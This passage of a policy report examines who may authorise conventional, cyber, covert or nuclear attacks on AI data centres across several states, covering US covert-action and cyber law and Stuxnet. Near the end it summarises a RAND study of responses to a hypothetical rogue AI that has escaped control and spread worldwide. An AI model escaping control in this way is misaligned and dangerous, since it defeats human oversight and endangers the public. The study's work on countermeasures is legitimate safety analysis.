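Iran's constitution gives the supreme leader command of the armed forces and the power to declare war. The president chairs the Supreme National Security Council, which sets defence policy, but its decisions take effect only when the leader confirms them. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that the decision to go to war "is not with the government in law", according to The New Region, a news site in Iraqi Kurdistan. The Revolutionary Guard (IRGC), which controls Iran's missile forces, answers directly to the leader.

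Iran had no supreme leader when its drones first hit Amazon's data centres on 1 March. American and Israeli forces had killed Ali Khamenei the day before, and his son Mojtaba did not succeed him until 8 March. Iran's constitution gives most of the leader's duties to a temporary council of three during such a gap.

The IRGC could act anyway because it had delegated authority far down the ranks before the war, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The delegation was meant to keep it fighting if its commanders died, and it gave mid-ranking officers the power to attack neighbouring states. Iran's deputy defence minister said commanders had named successors three ranks deep. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi told Al Jazeera that units were acting on "general instructions given to them in advance" rather than direct orders from the political leadership.

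This makes it more likely that an IRGC commander launched the first Gulf strikes under earlier instructions than on a new order from Tehran that night. Araghchi had an obvious reason to distance politicians from attacks on Iran's neighbours, but the Reuters report also relies on six sources with close knowledge of the IRGC. The instructions remain secret. If they listed Amazon's sites, someone senior chose the targets before the war, but if they only told units to hit American interests in the Gulf, an officer probably chose the buildings.

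Iran's civilian leaders could not reliably stop the attacks. Gulf News' *Iran apologises for strikes on Gulf states, but attacks continue* reports that strikes went on despite an announcement by the temporary leadership council. On 17 April Araghchi declared the Strait of Hormuz "completely open", but the next day the IRGC's navy attacked commercial ships and closed the strait, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, April 18, 2026* (2026). An Iranian diplomat's promise to spare data centres would therefore offer little assurance unless the IRGC had agreed to it.

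Iran has since tried to restore central control. In August Mojtaba Khamenei issued decrees naming senior commanders and a new secretary of the Supreme National Security Council (Fortune, 2026). He also ordered the armed forces to finish merging their General Staff with the headquarters that runs wartime operations. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, August 10, 2026* (2026) judges that Iran's leaders probably expect the merger to speed up wartime decisions. It cannot confirm that Khamenei made the appointments himself, so even a strike ordered in his name may not be his decision.

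### Israel

Israel's army answers to the government as a whole, through the defence minister, and the prime minister is not commander-in-chief. Israeli law requires a government decision before the country starts a war or takes military action that is almost certain to lead to one. The government may leave that decision to the security cabinet, a committee of senior ministers. In 2018 parliament let the prime minister and defence minister decide alone in extreme circumstances, but repealed the provision within months.

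The prime minister still has considerable influence, since he chairs the meeting and largely controls when ministers see the plan. Smaller operations and immediate self-defence need no such vote. A strike on a weak state's data centre might therefore not need one if officials predicted that it would not lead to war. As with the US Justice Department's test, the officials who want the strike may also make that prediction.

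Israel's attack on Syria's nuclear reactor in September 2007 shows how its system can handle a preventive strike. The security cabinet approved the attack and left the timing to the prime minister and two other ministers. Ministers had a real opportunity to object, but Israel did not officially acknowledge the attack until 2018, so the public could not question their reasons before then.

The attorney general advises the government on the law. The Military Advocate General, the army's senior lawyer, handles the law on targeting and does not take orders from commanders on legal questions.

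### The United Kingdom

In Britain the power to use force is part of the royal prerogative, a set of powers that ministers exercise on behalf of the Crown. The prime minister can legally order an attack without asking MPs, as the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action* explains. In 2011 the government said it would observe a convention that the House of Commons should have a chance to debate military action before it begins, except in an emergency.

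*Does Parliament decide on war?* (Strong, 2023) shows how much the convention of asking MPs before military action depends on the prime minister. In August 2013 David Cameron asked MPs to support military action in Syria, lost by 285 votes to 272 and dropped the plan. Two years later he approved two drone strikes on members of Islamic State without asking MPs, saying the operations required speed and secrecy. In 2018 Theresa May ordered an attack in Syria much like the one MPs had rejected, without holding a vote. She told MPs that the decision was hers and that their job was to hold her to account for it.

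The House of Commons Library has suggested that premeditated offensive action now needs MPs' prior approval. A preventive strike on a data centre would count as such action. But MPs had no vote on the British strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen in January 2024, which had been under discussion for days. A prime minister who wanted to surprise the target would probably call the strike an emergency and explain it afterwards.

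#### American strikes from British bases

On the weekend the Iran war began, Prime Minister Keir Starmer decided that Britain would not join the first strikes, a choice he called "deliberate" in his *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran* (2026). That Sunday evening, after Iran had attacked several Gulf states, he let the United States use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers. He told MPs on Monday that this was collective self-defence, and the government published a summary of its legal advice. Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd March 2026* (2026) records the debate.

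By 23 March the permission had been extended to Iranian sites used to attack shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Liberal Democrats' *Starmer permission for US use of British bases must have Parliamentary vote* (2026). Andy Burnham kept the policy when he became prime minister in July. Senior ministers and security officials had agreed on it before he took office, as i24NEWS's *Burnham approves use of UK bases for some US strikes on Iran* (2026) reports.

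One MP asked whether Britain could refuse individual American targets. The defence minister Al Carns replied only that the agreement's purpose was action against missile facilities (Parallel Parliament, *Iran*, 2026). Outsiders therefore know which types of target Britain approved, but not whether anyone in London checks each target. An Iranian data centre would fall outside the published terms unless it supported missile launches or attacks on ships.

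Carns also declined to promise a Commons vote before foreign forces launch operations from British bases. According to Parallel Parliament's *Military Operations* (2026), he said the government considers such requests case by case. Jeremy Corbyn's *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* would have required MPs' approval both for British deployments and for foreign use of the bases, but it did not become law. Strong warns that any such law would need many exceptions and might move political arguments into the courts.

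### The six systems compared

The table covers conventional strikes abroad. The arrest warrants in Russia's row include those the International Criminal Court issued in 2024 over strikes on Ukraine's electricity system.

| State | Who orders | Who can block | Legal review | Later accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Xi, as commission chairman | Nobody in practice | Military lawyers, whose role in targeting is not public | Party discipline, under Xi's control |
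| Russia | The president | The Federation Council in law, though it has not refused | Military lawyers, whose findings are secret | Very little at home; international arrest warrants |
| Ukraine | The president, with the Stavka | Foreign suppliers, for their own missiles | Military lawyers, whose findings are secret | Parliament and the press, but no elections under martial law |
| Iran | The supreme leader, or IRGC officers with delegated authority | The leader, if the IRGC obeys | No public evidence of how it works | Dismissal by the leader |
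| Israel | The security cabinet if war is almost certain to follow; otherwise often the prime minister and defence minister | A majority of ministers, if the action needs a vote | Attorney general and Military Advocate General | Parliament, courts and elections |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | The cabinet, or MPs if the prime minister asks them | Attorney general and military lawyers | Parliament, public inquiries and elections |

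### Do democracies check strikes more?

Recent decisions only partly support the common assumption that democracies control the use of force more tightly because their leaders answer to legislatures, courts and voters. In the cases above, a legislature prevented an attack only once, in Britain in 2013. The US Congress voted on the 2026 war with Iran only after the bombing had begun. Russia's Federation Council voted in advance, but a vote restrains a leader only if the leader could lose it, and the council never refused.

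Public votes also make it hard to keep an attack secret. Cameron and May both gave practical reasons for not asking MPs first, and a leader planning a single night of missile strikes could give the same reasons. A vote by ministers is easier to keep secret, so Israel's system may be a more realistic check on one strike than a vote in parliament. Its weakness is that the ministers usually depend on the prime minister's political support, and outsiders cannot test the intelligence they see.

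Democracies are better at holding leaders to account after an attack. Starmer faced hostile questions in Parliament the day after he opened the bases, and had to explain why doing so was lawful. Authoritarian governments also explain their strikes, and Russia's Defence Ministry has given more specific reasons for hitting data centres than Zelensky has. But since 2022 Russians who dispute the ministry's account have risked prison for spreading "false information" about the armed forces.

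The record leaves out strikes that a minister or lawyer stopped in private. Democracies may have more of these than other states, but nobody can count them. The evidence that democratic leaders must answer for strikes afterwards is therefore stronger than the evidence that anyone restrains them beforehand.

### What allies must agree

A NATO operation needs the agreement of every member, but a member acting alone does not need NATO's approval. To bomb a data centre, the United States would need permission only from countries whose bases it wanted to use. Under a 1952 understanding, the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency is a joint decision. A 1960 agreement requires the United States to consult Japan before launching most combat operations from bases there, which would matter in a strike on China. A host's refusal may change a strike's route without preventing it, since the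 first attack on Iran went ahead without Britain.

Refusing does not guarantee a host's safety either. A drone hit the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus on the second night of the war. Starmer said American bombers were not using the base and that Iran had probably launched the drone before he announced his decision. The National's *‘Iran smells weakness’* (2026) reports that in October an MP listed Akrotiri, Diego Garcia and Fairford, in England, as bases Iran had tried to attack. Burnham blamed the IRGC for the Fairford plot, but Iran denied it. Police had found petrol near that base but no viable explosive, and the United States removed its B-1 bombers.

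Under Article 4 of NATO's founding treaty, members consult whenever one of them believes its security is under threat. Article 5 treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but each ally chooses its own response, which need not be military. Article 6 limits this guarantee mainly to Europe, North America and the North Atlantic. The guarantee clearly covers Fairford and excludes Diego Garcia, but whether it covers Akrotiri is arguable.

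A data centre's location matters more than its owner in determining whether NATO's Article 5 covers it. An American company's site in Warsaw is on NATO territory, unlike the same company's site in Dubai. If a Russian missile destroyed a Polish data centre that ran targeting software for Ukraine's army, Poland could call for consultations at once, but NATO could invoke Article 5 only if all the allies agreed. Some might hesitate to risk war over a building they had not known was used for military work.

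A host government can be unaware that a foreign military is using computing on its territory, because the controls on bases do not cover computing. A foreign air force needs the host government's permission to fly bombers from its territory, but a foreign army may need only a commercial contract to rent servers there. The NATO treaty does not require anyone to tell the host or the other allies. Governments could require cloud companies to report foreign military work and could decide in advance whether to allow it, as Britain does when the United States asks to use an airfield.

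## Who may order cyber or covert sabotage of data centres

A government that does not want to ask allies for bases or its legislature for a vote can try to sabotage a data centre instead of bombing it. It can use hackers or someone who works at the site, and hide its role in the damage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put covert sabotage directly after espionage on their escalation ladder, so a government that followed their order would decide on sabotage before it considered missiles.

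In most countries, far fewer people take part in a decision to sabotage a data centre covertly or by cyber attack than in a decision to order a military strike on one. Sabotage seldom endangers the attacker's own forces, and it may fail if word gets out, so officials have little reason to consult widely. Many cyber operations also cause too little physical damage to count as a use of force, so the rules on going to war do not apply to them.

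The United States has unusually detailed public rules on sabotage. The two main routes are covert action and clandestine military cyber operations, and the choice between them determines who must approve an operation and who in Congress learns of it.

### Covert action

*Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) defines covert action as government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the U.S. role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. Secretly sabotaging a foreign company's AI training run would fit that definition. The Central Intelligence Agency normally carries out covert action.

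Only the president can authorise a covert action, through a "finding" that it is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and important to national security. The finding must be in writing, name every agency with a significant part in the action, and state whether outsiders, such as a foreign intelligence service, will take part. In an emergency the president may decide first but must put the finding in writing within 48 hours. A finding may not authorise anything that violates the Constitution or an American statute, but section 3093 does not mention international law.

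The president must normally report the finding to the intelligence committees of both chambers before the action begins. In "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in total. The president must give reasons for doing so, and the other committee members then get a general description. Within 180 days the president must either show them the finding or justify withholding it for longer. The president can also start without telling anyone in Congress, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

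On paper this is stricter than the procedure for a missile strike, which the president can report up to 48 hours afterwards, but the committees have no veto and members who object cannot say so in public. In 2003, after a restricted briefing on a secret surveillance programme, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he could not consult his staff or lawyers. A plan to sabotage a data centre would raise technical questions at least as hard.

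Congress was once told even less about covert actions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), observers described earlier notices as oral, often cursory and limited to the committees' leaders and one or two senior staff. Since 2010 the law has required written reports of findings. Congress can also refuse to fund a covert action, but, as with missile strikes, that does little to stop one that uses existing tools.

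### Clandestine military cyber operations

In American usage, a covert operation hides who is responsible, while a clandestine one hides the operation itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* acknowledges that the distinction can be uncertain. The distinction has almost disappeared for cyber operations. Section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, describes a clandestine operation as one the government intends will not be "apparent or acknowledged publicly", which is nearly the same wording that defines covert action.

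Section 394 classes clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which section 3093 excludes from covert action. The secretary of defense can therefore authorise them without a presidential finding or advance notice to the intelligence committees.

Congress has not given physical sabotage the same blanket exemption. If American soldiers secretly wrecked a foreign data centre when no war was under way or expected, lawyers would probably call it covert action and ask for a presidential finding. Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, might not need a finding to do similar damage remotely.

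It is debatable whether sabotaging a peaceful AI project qualifies as a clandestine military operation. Section 394 authorises operations to defend the United States and its allies, and a company that trains a model has attacked neither. But the section also covers operations meant to deter hostilities, which is how supporters of MAIM might describe sabotage. It also includes military plans that the president or secretary approves in anticipation of hostilities "or as directed by the President or the Secretary", and a willing lawyer could argue that this last phrase covers almost any order.

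A 2022 law offers another possible basis for cyber sabotage. It lets the president authorise Cyber Command to act in foreign networks against an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" by a foreign power on the US government or critical infrastructure. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already gaining access to infrastructure networks for use in a future crisis. A president could treat these intrusions as such a campaign. However, the American response would still have to deter or defend against those attacks, and delaying a rival's next AI model would seldom do so.

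Congress usually hears about military cyber operations afterwards. Under section 395 of the same title of the U.S. Code, the secretary must notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive" operation. An operation against a country that the United States is not openly fighting is sensitive if officials rate at least one of several risks, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, as medium or high. If they rate every risk as low, the committees may learn of the operation only at a quarterly briefing, though a separate rule requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber tool it has approved as a weapon. The department that wants to carry out the operation therefore also makes the risk estimates that determine how soon Congress hears of it.

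The 48-hour rule does not clearly cover preparations either. Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a later conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the section's definition of covered operations, but it still includes only those "intended to achieve a cyber effect". Cyber Command could gain access to a data centre's network and keep it for months before it had to notify the committees under this section.

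The table compares the American routes for an attack in peacetime.

| Route | Who approves | Who in Congress hears, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | The president | Both chambers, within 48 hours after it begins |
| Covert action | The president, in a finding | The intelligence committees or eight leaders, normally before it begins |
| Sensitive military cyber operation | The president or the secretary of defense, perhaps a subordinate | The defence committees, within 48 hours afterwards |
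| Other clandestine military cyber operation | The same | The defence committees, usually at a quarterly briefing |

### Approval without the president

A directive that President Obama signed in 2012 required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In August 2018 Congress passed a defence act that affirmed the defence secretary's authority over military cyber operations. The Trump administration then issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which let the Defense Department and Cyber Command authorise operations without White House approval, according to CyberScoop's *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*.

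The memorandum is classified, so outsiders do not know which targets the secretary may approve, how far down the secretary may delegate that power, or whether destroying a large foreign data centre would still need the president's signature.

Supporters of the delegation stress speed. In a letter to President Biden, published in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture*, lawmakers wrote that Congress had wanted the government to be "more agile and forward" in offensive cyber operations. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, replied in CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops* that focusing on speed ignores other concerns, such as whether a third country might feel the United States had violated its sovereignty while attacking someone else.

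The State Department had similar complaints. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* reports that NSPM-13 largely prevented the department from informing foreign countries whose private networks an operation would use, which actually slowed operations down. The Biden administration set out to give the White House and the State Department more oversight. It also wanted to stop military operations from disrupting diplomacy or American spying, according to The National Interest's *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware*. The Pentagon nevertheless kept broad powers. In *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations*, Lin (2022) considered the problem poorly framed as a contest between the White House and the Pentagon.

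Unnamed sources told Nextgov/FCW that the second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13 (*Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, 2025). One said the administration wanted to "take off the kid gloves" at agencies that already have the power to hack. After the White House published its cyber strategy in March 2026, Just Security expected further orders on offensive operations. No revised text of NSPM-13 is public.

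The office responsible for carrying out the strategy has also lost its director, Sean Cairncross, whom Trump removed as national cyber director in November 2026. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is filling in. Clayton's intelligence post already makes him responsible for keeping Congress informed of covert action, so one official now holds two posts that, if held separately, might have let two people question a plan.

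Recent orders show approval moving from the president to officials below him. About five weeks before the midterm elections, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered Cyber Command to "disrupt and neutralise" foreign interference, as Mediafax's *Ordin fără precedent înaintea alegerilor din SUA* reports, citing CNN. In August Trump let vetted private companies attack the networks of foreign criminal groups. An official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security approve these operations. The companies may destroy computer systems, but may not conduct operations that amount to a use of force or are likely to cause serious injury, according to Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026).

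According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, the companies may not target state-directed hackers. A rival government's AI project is therefore well outside the programme. This limit may be hard to keep in practice because criminal hackers and the government are difficult to tell apart in Russia, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*. A company that damaged a data centre while pursuing a ransomware gang could unknowingly hit a government customer too.

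The argument for acting quickly is much weaker for data centres than for hackers, who can abandon a server within hours. A large campus takes years to build and cannot move. Officials who want to sabotage one usually have time to ask the president for approval, and they should, because the consequences could be serious.

### Stuxnet

The best-known precedent is the Stuxnet worm's attack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Neither the United States nor Israel has officially admitted responsibility. Most of what the public knows about how the attack was approved comes from David Sanger, a New York Times journalist who interviewed American, European and Israeli officials.

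According to Sanger, President George W. Bush authorised the operation, and American and Israeli specialists developed it together. Bush urged his successor, Barack Obama, to preserve it. Obama received regular updates and approved each new stage himself. In the summer of 2010 the worm spread to computers outside the plant, where security researchers found it. Obama met Vice President Joe Biden and CIA director Leon Panetta to discuss whether to stop the operation, and decided to continue.

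The president therefore had closer control over the decision than section 394 now requires for a military cyber operation. The worm itself was harder to control, and when it escaped, Obama had to decide again without knowing how much Iran had learned. The officials had counted on Iran blaming faulty parts or its own engineers.

The government has never published a finding for Stuxnet, so outsiders cannot say what Bush authorised or which members of Congress he told. After Sanger's account appeared in 2012, the FBI investigated the leak. James Cartwright, a retired general who had helped to devise the operation, pleaded guilty in 2016 to lying to investigators about his contacts with journalists. Obama pardoned him before sentencing. No public inquiry examined whether the operation itself had been lawful or wise.

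### Britain and China

Britain's National Cyber Force brings together the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, chiefly GCHQ, which handles electronic spying. A secretary of state, usually the foreign secretary, can authorise the intelligence agencies' work abroad under the Intelligence Services Act 1994. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary and their likely consequences reasonable. The authorisation protects those involved from liability under British law and normally lasts six months. The defence secretary approves operations that the armed forces conduct under military authority.

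MPs do not vote on such operations. An independent commissioner, who is a senior judge, reviews the intelligence agencies' authorisations. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can examine some operations after they end, but it generally needs the prime minister's agreement to examine one still under way. British law requires a minister to sign the decision, much as American covert-action law requires the president to sign a finding, but it gives Parliament less notice than Congress receives.

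China publishes almost nothing about who may order cyber or covert sabotage of data centres. Its military Cyberspace Force has answered to the Central Military Commission since 2024, so Xi Jinping, who chairs the commission, could order an attack. The Ministry of State Security, a civilian agency, also runs hacking operations and uses private contractors. Outsiders do not know which operations need Xi's approval or whether the two organisations check each other's plans. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* reports that in late August 2026 China revised its law on mobilising civilian resources and personnel for defence. The revision may increase the number of people who could help with a cyberattack, but it does not show who would order one.

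### What secrecy does to control

A small group is more likely to miss something important. Suppose Arden's intelligence chief wants to disable Corvia's data centre and tells only the prime minister and six specialists. They may know the network well but not know that a hospital relying on the site has no backup, or that a spy inside the company would lose access if the site shut down. A wider group might include someone who knows. Secrecy also protects the decision from later criticism, because the public cannot ask about an attack the government denies.

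Corvia, meanwhile, may mistake an intruder who is only spying for one preparing an attack, and Arden cannot correct the mistake without admitting responsibility.

However, deniable action may keep a conflict small. The political scientist Austin Carson argues in *Secret Wars* (2018) that rival governments sometimes help to hide each other's interventions because exposure would create pressure to escalate. Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft in the Korean War, and the US government knew but kept quiet. Israel's silence after it bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Sanger reports that one American aim in Stuxnet was to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. Iran did not respond with open military force, although later cyberattacks on American banks may have been partly in retaliation.

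These cases are good evidence that denial can give a victim a way to avoid war. The evidence is weaker for AI projects, because a company with thousands of employees and anxious investors might not keep quiet about a ruined training run, even if its government wanted it to. The cases also justify secrecy only towards the public and the other side. A government can deny sabotage abroad and still require its leader to approve the operation and inform a legislative committee beforehand, as American law normally does for covert action.

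## Who may order a nuclear attack, and whether computing could become its target

The US president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent, a power officials call sole authority. The Congressional Research Service traces this power to the president's constitutional role as commander-in-chief. Before the CIA sabotages a foreign data centre, the president must sign a written finding and normally notify Congress, but a nuclear attack requires neither step.

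### How an American president orders nuclear use

The usual account begins with a warning that enemy missiles are on their way.

1. In an emergency conference, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and senior commanders assess the attack and explain the options to the president, who may also consult allies.
2. The president chooses an option. A military aide who is always nearby carries a briefcase, the "football", which reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. If time allows, the president can ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, for a different plan.
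3. The president proves his or her identity to officers at the Pentagon with codes that are reportedly on a card called the "biscuit".
4. The order goes to the Pentagon and STRATCOM, which prepares and launches the weapons.

For a first strike there would be no incoming attack to assess, and the president would start the process.

The officers who check the codes confirm only that the order comes from the president, not that the intelligence is sound or the attack wise. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in a 2021 memorandum that he would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure the president was "fully informed" of its implications. He could argue against the attack there, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president.

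The main practical reason for giving one person this power is lack of time. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a nearby submarine in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

That reason hardly applies to data centres. A rival's training run lasts weeks or months, and losing computing to a conventional attack would not normally stop the United States from retaliating later. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the latest formal review of American nuclear policy, expects "time for full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. A president considering using nuclear weapons over computing would therefore have time to ask Congress, but would not need its consent.

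### The duty to refuse an unlawful order

Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM, has written that members of the military must follow orders "provided they are legal and have come from competent authority". They would have to refuse an order to destroy a city merely to punish its people. The Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultations and a changed order than to a refusal.

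This safeguard is weakest when the president picks a plan from the book. Lawyers review nuclear plans as staff officers prepare them, so those who receive the order have reason to presume it is lawful. But the lawyers can't know when a president will use the plan. An attack that would be lawful late in a major war might be plainly unlawful in peacetime, and a submarine crew can't check the reasons for its orders.

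If no prepared plan covered a particular data centre, the president would have to ask for a new one. Lawyers could then object before anyone sent a launch order, so the safeguard should work better for a deliberate strike on computing than for a reply to incoming missiles. But the president could dismiss a commander who refused and give the order to a successor.

### Bills to require Congress's approval

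The U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced by Senator Edward Markey, would forbid spending federal money on a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. It counts any nuclear attack as first use unless the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president "that there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States, its territories or its allies.

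Under this bill, if conventional missiles destroyed American data centres, the president could not respond with a nuclear weapon unless Congress agreed. The definition may cover more than the bill's supporters intend. Read literally, it would stop the president from launching while enemy nuclear missiles were still in the air, because no nuclear strike would yet have taken place.

Other bills would adopt a no-first-use policy or require the secretary of defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order if Congress has not declared war. Members could then object publicly but could not veto the order.

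None of these bills has become law. *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (wtfvote.us, 2025), a legislation-tracking page, lists no action on the House version after its referral to committees. Markey also drafted the restriction as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. Senate, 2025). Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

A president might also challenge such a law in court. Whether Congress can limit the power to launch is an "unresolved question", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*. Congress has a good argument when first use would start a war, because the Constitution gives it the power to declare one. The argument is weaker once the country is at war, because the choice of weapons then looks more like a commander's decision.

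### Russia, China, Britain and France

Russia's published doctrine gives the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly also have nuclear briefcases, and the General Staff passes the order to the forces. Outsiders disagree about whether either man must confirm the order, so it is unclear whether President Vladimir Putin can order a strike alone, as the American president can.

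China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission. Chinese public documents do not specify whether its chairman, Xi Jinping, may order a nuclear attack alone or needs the other members' agreement. The difference matters less now that purges have left the commission with only one other active member.

In Britain only the prime minister, or a deputy the prime minister chose for this purpose, can authorise nuclear use. Each new prime minister also writes sealed letters to the commanders of Britain's missile submarines, with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. In France the president decides, and the chief of the defence staff has the order carried out. Neither country requires a vote in parliament.

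China is the only one of these five states that promises never to use nuclear weapons first, and it has done so since its first nuclear test in 1964. India, which is not one of the five, makes a similar promise but reserves the right to respond with nuclear weapons to a major chemical or biological attack. These pledges offer some reassurance about present policy, but a government can withdraw them, as Russia did in 1993 with the pledge the Soviet Union had made in 1982.

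The table gives the published condition in each state's policy that comes closest to covering an attack on computing.

| State | Who decides | Promises no first use? | Closest published condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The president | No | A narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects |
| Russia | The president | No | Attacks on critical state or military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response |
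| China | The Central Military Commission, under Xi | Yes | None |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | No | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies |
| France | The president | No | A threat to its "vital interests", which it deliberately leaves undefined |

Britain also promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that comply with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2021 it reserved the right to review that promise if emerging technologies threatened an impact comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. It did not mention AI, but a future government could argue that a sufficiently dangerous AI system fits the description.

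### Would a state use nuclear weapons against data centres?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME is the best-known text to connect nuclear war with AI computing. In it, he accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs, and wanted governments to rank preventing human extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange. He proposed a conventional airstrike, and later added that if he had meant the first use of nuclear weapons, he would have written that.

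A study from the research organisation RAND considers a nuclear explosion directly, but for a different emergency. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, supposes that an AI system has escaped control, spread across computers around the world and become an imminent, catastrophic threat. He examines three responses:

- a nuclear explosion at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse would disrupt electronics over a wide area
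- a shutdown of the global internet
- the use of specialised AI systems against the rogue one

He chose the three partly because one country could, in principle, carry them out quickly and alone. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of the study, he found none of them reliable or effective. All are highly uncertain, would severely harm bystanders and would be very hard to carry out.

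The study gives no support to a nuclear attack on a rival's data centre, because in its scenario the system is already running in many places and the loss of one building would achieve little. However, sole authority would allow an American president to try the nuclear option, even though the electromagnetic pulse could damage hospitals and power systems in countries that had never agreed to the attempt. Those countries might also have no reliable way to tell the attempt from the start of a nuclear war.

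The military case for using nuclear weapons against a single known site is very weak. Ukrainian drones shut down two Yandex data centres completely and part of a third. An attacker that can get the same result with conventional weapons has no reason to accept the deaths, the fallout and the danger of nuclear retaliation.

Two developments could change that calculation. First, leaders could come to regard their AI projects as the foundation of national power. American nuclear strategy aims to threaten "what adversary leadership values most", as the Department of Defense put it in 2022, so planners might then consider threatening those projects too. Second, a government could move its computing deep underground to survive a conventional attack, which could give an enemy a reason to consider a nuclear one. The Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) refers to both conventional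 and nuclear capabilities against North Korea's deeply buried facilities. Both possibilities are inferences from general policy, and neither document discusses data centres as nuclear targets.

An all-out nuclear war would destroy many data centres even if nobody targeted them, because they stand near cities, military bases or power stations. An official who approved such an attack might never have considered its effect on computing.

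### Could an attack on computing bring a nuclear reply?

#### The American threshold

The United States does not rule out a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack. Under the 2018 review, it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". The Department of Defense's examples included attacks on the "civilian population or infrastructure" of the United States, its allies or its partners, and attacks on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. A large enough attack on data centres could plausibly fit either category.

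An analysis published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called this wording unprecedented. The 2010 review had also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances, but the two documents differed sharply on what counted as extreme.

Critics particularly feared a nuclear response to hacking. Defense News' *yes a cyberattack could spur the president to launch a nuclear attack* (2018) reports that a leaked draft included attacks "in space and cyber space" among those that nuclear options should deter. The published version omitted those words but did not exclude cyberattacks, because the policy depends on how serious an attack is rather than on the method used. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals and the power grid across the country could still qualify for a nuclear response.

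The 2022 review replaced this language with a statement that nuclear weapons must deter nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". It no longer lists civilian infrastructure as an example, which suggests a somewhat higher threshold. But FAS's *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review* points out that "strategic" still covers non-nuclear attacks. The Biden administration also considered and rejected a no-first-use policy, because competitors were developing non-nuclear weapons that could cause strategic-level damage.

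The Trump administration began another review in March 2026. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, previewed it in August with Admiral Richard Correll, the commander of STRATCOM. Colby wanted "rationally employable, limited options", which probably means more types of tactical nuclear weapons, with shorter ranges and smaller explosions. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that both men confirmed the policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons would stay the same. They gave little indication of whether the new weapons were for starting a nuclear conflict or responding to one.

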